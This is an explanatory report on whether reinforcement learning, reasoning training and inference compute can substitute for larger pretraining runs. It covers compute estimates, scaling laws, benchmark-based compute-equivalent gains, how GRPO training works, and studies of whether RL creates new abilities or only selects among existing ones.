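# Whether reasoning, reinforcement learning and inference compute substitute for larger pretraining runs

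## Where AI developers spend compute, and what "substitute" could mean

A large language model produces text or computer code one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on large clusters of specialised chips and run them for users on similar chips. The computation used for both is called compute. Until about 2024, developers made their models more capable mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training. Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises on tasks, and from letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. This raises the question of whether these newer uses of compute can replace larger pretraining runs.

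### Three uses of the same chips

Pretraining starts from a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have no useful values yet. The network predicts the next token in a huge body of text and code, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more likely. The result is called a base model. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

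In reinforcement learning (RL), the pretrained model generates its own complete attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A reward is verifiable when a program can check the result, for instance by comparing an answer with the known one or running tests on code. RL gives a model much less to learn from per token than pretraining does. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas a rollout of many thousands of tokens may end in a single pass or fail.

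Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer customers or for the company's own use. It includes generating any chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. RL also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to generate every rollout.

Developers can move most of their chips between these uses, so the uses compete. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). The final training run of a released model accounts for only a small part of the R&D half. At the three companies for which Epoch AI compared the figures, most R&D compute spending went to other work, much of it experiments.

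### What training and running a model cost

Two rules of thumb turn these uses into numbers. Both appear in the work of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Each of these operations is one FLOP, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The sum is 6N per token, and training on D tokens therefore takes:

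training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N in both rules is the number of active parameters.

A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it later generates. A 500-token answer therefore takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 2 × 10¹⁵. Inference compute would match pretraining compute after 60 billion short answers or 3 billion long ones. In general, the two are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, notes that cumulative inference costs now rival training costs and in some cases exceed them. In RL, a rollout token takes 2N FLOP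 to generate, where N is the number of active parameters, and about 6N more if the developer trains on it.

Both rules are approximations that underestimate the compute needed for long answers. They leave out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra computation equals the amount the rules count when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside it). For a width of 10,000, that is 120,000 tokens, which an AI agent on a long task can reach. FLOP counts also leave out the time chips spend waiting. Erdil shows that a chip generating text must keep reading the model's parameters from memory, and if it serves too few requests at once, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. A FLOP of inference can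 then take more chip time than a FLOP of training.

### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources behind it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they chose model size well for each budget and had enough data, the loss L fell with compute C as a power law:

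L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Reducing it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again, or a hundred times the original amount. To halve the loss, a developer must double compute 20 times, an increase of about a million times. Ord works through this arithmetic in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) and finds the same pattern in OpenAI's releases, where GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3, and users saw one clear step each time.

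Loss does not directly measure a model's usefulness. Ord allows that a model's economic value may rise far faster than its loss falls, and the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 were worth a lot to OpenAI. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result, to about a third each year on the estimate Ord uses. But they shift the whole curve without making it less steep, so each step still takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before. Any use of compute meant to replace pretraining has to beat these poor but dependable returns.

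### Why the growth may not last

Developers kept improving their models by multiplying their compute budgets. Ord estimates that OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Pretraining runs then grew little for a while, and developers turned to RL, which produced the first reasoning models in late 2024.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold in total. The trend is least certain at its recent end, because the companies with the most advanced models have disclosed little about their training since early 2025.

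This growth has come from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Run length is close to its limit. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and argues that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, more slowly than frontier training compute. Training compute can keep outgrowing that capacity only if frontier runs use a larger share of it each year.

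Frontier labs still have room to increase their compute faster than the world total. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than total chip production. To keep their compute growing 4 times a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

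Power use leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly tripling each year. Five more years of tripling would bring the company to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. The cost of frontier training runs has also been growing by 3.5 times a year. At that pace, a run that costs $500 million, the current figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would cost about $260 billion five years later.

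None of this establishes when a slowdown would begin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits on energy, chips or data. It also treats growth at current rates as feasible until around then, which would mean about 3,000-fold growth. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 125-fold growth over four or five years is only about 3-fold a year, which implies a slowdown before 2030. Growth could also continue through a slowdown. You stresses that even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips themselves would keep improving.

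### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who ask whether RL and inference can substitute for pretraining may mean different things, and evidence for one kind of substitution is often weak evidence for another.

One meaning of "substitute", which can be called the saving sense, is that a developer reaches the same capability with less total compute. Testing this means holding capability fixed and adding up the compute used for pretraining, RL and all inference over the model's life. The volume of use matters a great deal, because a larger pretraining run happens once, while a longer chain of thought adds compute to every answer. An approach that uses less total compute for a thousand hard research problems may therefore use more for a billion everyday questions.

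In the growth sense, "substitute" means that models keep improving at a good pace although pretraining runs have stopped growing. Total compute may still rise steeply, with the increase going to RL and inference. Those could be less efficient than pretraining and still count as substitutes in this sense, as long as developers can afford them. The evidence since 2024 mostly concerns this sense. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Yet OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, so these gains are poor evidence that developers could have had the same progress for less.

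The slowdown sense is the most demanding, because RL and inference would have to sustain progress while growth in total compute slows. A developer can expand one use faster than the total only by reducing the share left for others, which can't continue for long. If a use starts with a tenth of a fixed budget and grows fivefold a year, it will take up the whole budget in less than a year and a half. After that, progress depends on better algorithms and whatever growth in compute remains.

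### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other, as with trucks and drivers, and substitutes when more of one makes the other less necessary. How long substitution in the growth sense can last depends on which description fits pretraining and the compute spent on RL and inference. If a stronger base model makes RL and inference more valuable, a developer who stops enlarging the base model will gain less from each further increase in RL or thinking time than one who keeps enlarging it.

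Inputs that can be traded for each other may still be complements. Suppose performance were proportional to pretraining compute multiplied by inference compute. A developer could substitute one for the other, halving the first and doubling the second without losing performance. The two would also be complements, because an extra unit of inference compute would improve performance more when the pretraining run was larger.

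Pretraining itself works somewhat like this. Kaplan and colleagues found that model size and data must grow together. If either stays fixed, increasing the other improves performance less and less, and a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Within limits, though, a developer can match a larger model by training a smaller one on more data. An essay on reasoning models from Epoch AI uses this example to explain the tradeoff between training and inference compute. The smaller model takes more compute to train to the same performance, but less to run.

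The same essay describes a case in which RL and inference compute are complements. Models with little RL, such as the original GPT-4, gained little from longer thinking, and better prompts soon stopped helping. Using much more inference compute became worthwhile only after RL taught models to write long chains of thought that improve their answers.

The more recent *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten model versions on 71 long research and engineering tasks and related each model's progress to its scores on 29 other benchmarks. A model's gains from further computation depended on its existing capabilities, and the capabilities associated with a good start differed from those associated with later growth. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores, which diverged as the models worked. Averaged over the task categories, the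 share of models improving fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last.

This fits the idea of complements only loosely. In the computer systems optimisation category, models with higher scores on several knowledge and science tests tended to improve less in the late stages, because they had made most of their gains early. Each comparison also covers only four or five models. Zheng and colleagues measured capability by benchmark scores, so their results cannot separate the contributions of pretraining and RL.

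## What the first reasoning models gained for little extra training

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. Their likely predecessor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that answers without a long chain of thought. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems. The May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored about 49% on each test, and o1 did far better on both. Yet Epoch AI thinks OpenAI most likely used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o. This result is the strongest evidence that RL and longer thinking can substitute for pretraining.

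The gain also appears in broader measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a time horizon of 30 minutes completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 30 minutes. The figures below, from data that Epoch AI published with its trend analyses, compare three reasoning models with their likely predecessors.

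| Predecessor | Reasoning model | ECI | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 129.4 → 142.7 | 9 → 39 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 18 → 27 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134.3 → 141.8 | 30 → 56 minutes |

The time horizon estimates are rough (the interval around o1's 39 minutes runs from 18 to 84 minutes), but all three pairs moved in the same direction on both measures. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without reasoning training. It probably took more training compute than o1 but scored 137.6 on the ECI, which is 5 points below o1 and 8 above GPT-4o.

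None of the pairs isolates the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI has not confirmed which model it built o1 on. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when used without extended thinking, as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the upgrade may include changes other than reasoning training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed far more about its models, but it had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so the improvement from V3 to R1 probably understates the full gain.

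### Converting a score into pretraining compute

To express such a jump in terms of pretraining, Epoch AI calculated a compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which GPT-4o's pretraining compute would have had to grow for it to match o1. The calculation relies on the regular way in which benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Epoch AI took models from one family, here OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve f that relates pretraining compute to score. Reading the curve backwards from o1's score gives the compute at which a GPT model without reasoning training should reach that score. Dividing this by C, the compute that OpenAI actually used for GPT-4o, gives the gain:

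compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(score of o1) / C

On GPQA Diamond, the result was about 9. Taken at face value, this means that adding at most 20% to training compute achieved what would otherwise have required adding 800%.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation on MATH level 5 and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a difficult American mathematics competition. It covered o1-preview, two settings of o1 that differ in how long the model thinks, o1's successor o3, and the Claude pair. The gains were between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH. Epoch AI thinks a tenfold gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design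 behind all these models, at least on these benchmarks.

A range from 1 to 100 is very wide. The S-curve is nearly flat close to a perfect score, so a small change in a high score moves the estimate a lot. Epoch AI also had few models to fit, and some may have seen the test questions during training. The method probably underestimates the gain, because later GPT models were better partly due to OpenAI's improved pretraining methods, but Epoch AI attributed their whole advantage to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so matching o1 seems to need less compute than it really would. For the largest gains, the comparison is hypothetical, because there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025.

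The compute-equivalent gain also counts only training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20, which accounts for roughly half of the measured gain. The result therefore supports substitution in the growth sense but doesn't settle it in the saving sense.

### What the reasoning training cost

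DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI reports Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the model's RL stage. At the time, leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars to pretrain a single model. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that figure, Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

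R1's $1 million RL stage was a larger expense relative to DeepSeek's budget than to an American company's. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 2.66 million chip-hours, which would cost a little over $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI puts pretraining V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the fine-tuning that turned it into R1 at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In both dollars and FLOP, the reasoning stage added a little under a fifth to the pretraining total. That was still good value, because the best models without reasoning training were taking about a year to gain the 6.6 ECI points that separate R1 from V3.

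For most other models, the RL share is close to a guess. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, puts additional training at between 1% and 100% of the original run. For Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the assumed range is 10% to 100% of pretraining compute. The upper figure comes from a slide at the model's launch in July 2025. If it is right, at least one company's RL stage had become as large as pretraining within a year of o1-preview.

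### Whether the gain shows in the overall trend

If reasoning training was worth as much as a tenfold larger pretraining run, the best available models should have improved abruptly, or started improving faster, once companies adopted it. Epoch AI looked for such a change in the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of about 90% (with a 90% interval of 30% to 210%). METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up of 40% from October 2024.

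The April date seems too early for reasoning models to explain the break, since OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September. Even the 90% interval for the break ends in August. The date is probably early because the method fits two lines that have to meet. They cannot represent a sudden jump, so the fit approximates a jump in September with a steeper line that starts earlier.

A later analysis supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted scores it had not yet been fitted to. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which did not have to meet, did best overall on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. In the ECI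 data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Extended backwards, they would cross in February 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model. The non-reasoning models that set records in June and September 2024 lie slightly below the non-reasoning line, so there is no sign that such models had already begun to improve faster that spring.

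The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. On the other three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well. Companies expanded RL, inference compute and written reasoning within the same few months, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed.

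### One speed-up at each company

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was really OpenAI's. The argument appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread the writer opened on the forum LessWrong in 2024. OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast, the company took the lead, and its trend became the industry's. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, when its scores also began to rise about twice as fast. The industry's best scores did not speed up a second time. On this reading, Anthropic's later speed-up was the same effect of large-scale RL, arriving about a year after OpenAI's.

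Epoch AI's ECI scores fit the Anthropic half of this account. Anthropic's scores rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then at an annual rate of about 22 points until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's rate seems to have more than doubled. Its scores rose by about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by about 16 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval implies an earlier rate of only about 6 points a year.

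The rival explanation is that AI agents, which write and test code with little supervision, sped up Anthropic's own research. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

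The public scores support nostalgebraist's explanation. If agents had sped up research across the industry, the best scores should have started rising faster again from late 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost exactly on the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models since 2024, and by mid-August 2026 no released model had scored higher. But METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released, and Mowshowitz argues that these rule out a constant rate of progress. Timing is also a problem for the RL explanation, because nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic began large-scale RL training only long after it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025.

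A third possibility is that the acceleration came partly from a return to larger models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump when Mythos, a model family larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In a passage that dprkay quotes, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But compute could still have shifted from pretraining to RL within the same total, which is all that nostalgebraist's explanation requires.

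The dispute affects how much can be concluded from the trend. If nostalgebraist is right, RL sped up progress at one company and then another, so the 2024 result was not just a product of one company's data or methods. If METR is right, the second speed-up is evidence about automated research, and the case for substitution depends mainly on the first speed-up.

### Mathematics, code and the first step

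Reasoning training helped on most benchmarks, but unevenly. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models, and an improvement of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. The gains were large in mathematics, programming and science, but very small on a test of creative fiction and on GeoBench, in which a model works out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview brought little improvement in personal writing and editing.

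Epoch AI's explanation is that RL works best when a program can easily check answers and pretraining has already given the model the relevant knowledge. Mathematical proofs meet both conditions, but video editing meets neither, because much of an editor's skill isn't written down and judging quality is slow and expensive. The pattern has exceptions. For example, o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. Most benchmark tasks have checkable answers, though, so average benchmark scores probably overstate how much reasoning training helps with work in general.

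The early gains are also weak evidence about later ones. Part of o1's advantage came from finding a method that worked, which a company can do only once. RL compute also started from a very low level. A developer whose RL stage uses 1% as much compute as pretraining can make that stage ten times larger and add only 9% to the whole training run. At the share DeepSeek had reached with R1, the same tenfold increase makes the whole run 2.4 times as large, and a second tenfold increase multiplies that by almost seven.

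## How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

Many published reasoning models were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO shifts a model towards the rollouts that did better than its other rollouts on the same task. How it works explains much of why RL takes a lot of compute and needs a capable base model.

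### One training step

A step begins with a batch of tasks. For each task, the current model generates a group of rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Shao and colleagues used 64 rollouts per question. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, gives 16 as the usual number in production. A grader then assigns each rollout a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

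Next, the training program compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the model from changing too fast, the training objective gives no further benefit for shifting a token's probability past a set limit in that step, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then generates rollouts for the next batch.

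Suppose the model generates 16 rollouts for a problem and 4 are correct. The group's average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update reinforces everything in the 4 correct rollouts, including any detours and mistakes that didn't affect the answer. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success much more strongly.

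If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, each one's reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about the task from the 16 full rollouts it generated. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls such groups degenerate. They are common when tasks are too hard. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups.

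### Why generating rollouts takes most of the time

Each update changes the model, and training works best on rollouts from the current version, so the developer has to keep generating new ones. For models with 32 billion parameters and rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens, He and colleagues found that generation took 91% of RL time in mathematics and 84% in programming. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95%. The share is lower when answers are short. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on ordinary production-style requests and 58% on a version with long chains of thought.

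By the rules of thumb given earlier, generating a rollout takes only a quarter of the FLOP, and training on it takes the rest. On He and colleagues' figures, each FLOP of generation therefore took roughly 15 to 30 times as long as a FLOP of training, so FLOP counts can greatly understate the chip time RL takes relative to pretraining.

Generation is slow partly because the chips must repeat the memory reads described earlier for every new token, whereas in training they can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. The simplest systems also wait for the longest rollout in a batch to finish before they update the model. In one step that He and colleagues monitored, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Rollouts also tend to get longer during training. In an example from He and colleagues, the average length grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 within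 320 steps.

Engineers can recover some of this time. He et al. used a model's earlier rollouts as drafts for its new ones, since 75% to 95% of the tokens could be reused. Combined with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast. Other systems start the next rollouts before the update is finished, but this risks training on the behaviour of an outdated model. Generating fewer rollouts per task can also help. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal et al., 2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 rollouts and found that both usually reached similar accuracy, but the smaller groups needed less compute early on.

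### How much a rollout can teach

Toby Ord, in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, both ask how much a model can learn from this generated text. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already partly predict the next token from the context, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

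A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit of information per rollout. For a 10,000-token rollout, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a rollout on the longest tasks models could handle in 2025 took about a million tokens, which would make the gap a factor of 3 million.

Patel's *bits per sample* adds that the yield also depends on the pass rate p, the chance that a rollout succeeds. A result that the model's record makes almost certain carries little information. The most that a pass-or-fail reward can supply, in bits, is:

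H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The table applies this formula to two rollout lengths and adds the chance that a group of 16 contains only failures or only successes.

| Pass rate | Most bits per rollout | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token rollouts | Tokens per bit, 1-million-token rollouts | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million | under 0.01% |
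| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 2.1 million | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12 million | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 880,000 | 88 million | 98% |

Patel assumes, by analogy with scaling laws, that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. A weak model would then spend most of its training at pass rates so low that RL supplies almost no information. Pretraining gets the model past these low pass rates because next-token prediction supplies the right answer even when the model would almost never guess it.

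These figures are ceilings, and Ord notes that they don't show how much a model actually learns. A reward that gives partial credit can also supply more than one bit. The larger problem for the argument is that RL works well despite supplying so little information. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open base model, for 200 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. That makes 1.6 million rollouts, and so at most 1.6 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining could supply as much information from about 550,000 tokens, the length of a few novels. That much extra pretraining text would probably do little for a model's mathematics, but this RL run raised the model's results across the mathematics benchmarks.

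The usual reply is that RL's bits are more useful. Beren Millidge, who at first found Ord's reasoning convincing, makes this argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative. Most of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a sentence on a web page, has little to do with solving a given task, whereas a reward measures only success at the task. Millidge notes that RL often brings strong gains within as few as ten steps, which would be nearly impossible in pretraining.

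Millidge also argues from a comparison with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers token by token. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts gives it a signal at every token, yet works less well than RL. Shao and colleagues found the same with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those rollouts and their tokens contain little that is new to it. The new information is which rollouts succeeded, and RL uses that too.

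Even on Millidge's account, a few well-targeted bits of information are enough only if the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. RL could not teach a model English from scratch. For the same reason, developers now often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts tokens in data that resembles the later RL tasks. This raises the model's pass rate on those tasks before RL begins.

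### New abilities or better selection

RL can reinforce only what the model has produced at least once. If that means it can only make existing abilities more reliable, its gains will stop at the best the base model can do, and going further will take more pretraining. If RL can also build new abilities, it could substitute for more pretraining for much longer.

Researchers usually test this with pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@N at a large N shows what share of problems the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage.

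*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another RL run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

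RL can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. In a made-up example, a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 drops from 96% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the reasoning its RL-trained version produced, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the base model sets the limit for the RL-trained one. Distillation, in which a model learns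 from the written reasoning of a stronger model, did raise coverage.

Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL training instead widened coverage, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open. According to Cheng and colleagues, the large gains generally appear on tasks where the base model has low coverage.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in experiments with Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. RL on mathematics problems most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

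They also compared the Qwen model's routes, or the main ideas behind its solutions, before and after RL. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions at both stages and had a language model extract the routes. RL reduced the average number of routes per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the responses after RL took a route absent from the 16 base responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, whereas 11 of the 16 responses after RL used binary search, which is faster.

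This doesn't show that RL created those approaches. If the base model uses an approach 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 samples will contain it. The base model also used binary search, a textbook method, on other problems.

Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an LLM first selects a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that succeed in training more likely, including on new problems that resemble the training problems. The LLM improves on new problems that suit these strategies and gets worse on those that need a strategy they have displaced.

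The same selection mechanism can widen or narrow coverage. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%, even if the model learns no new strategy. Selection could therefore explain wider coverage, but because the theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, it can't rule out that RL sometimes adds new ones.

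Chess shows the effects of RL in more detail, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of chess reasoning and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often reinforced a wrong move that was already likely. The model could already find the low-probability moves by sampling, so the result is more consistent with RL selecting among existing abilities than with it creating new ones.

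Two other examples are better candidates for new abilities. Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited by Shen and colleagues, argue that RL can combine existing skills into new ones. A model might then solve problems it could never solve before, even though it already knew each step. Patel gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which found a strategy new to human players. It learned by playing against itself, which kept its pass rate near 50%, and used a great deal of compute for its time.

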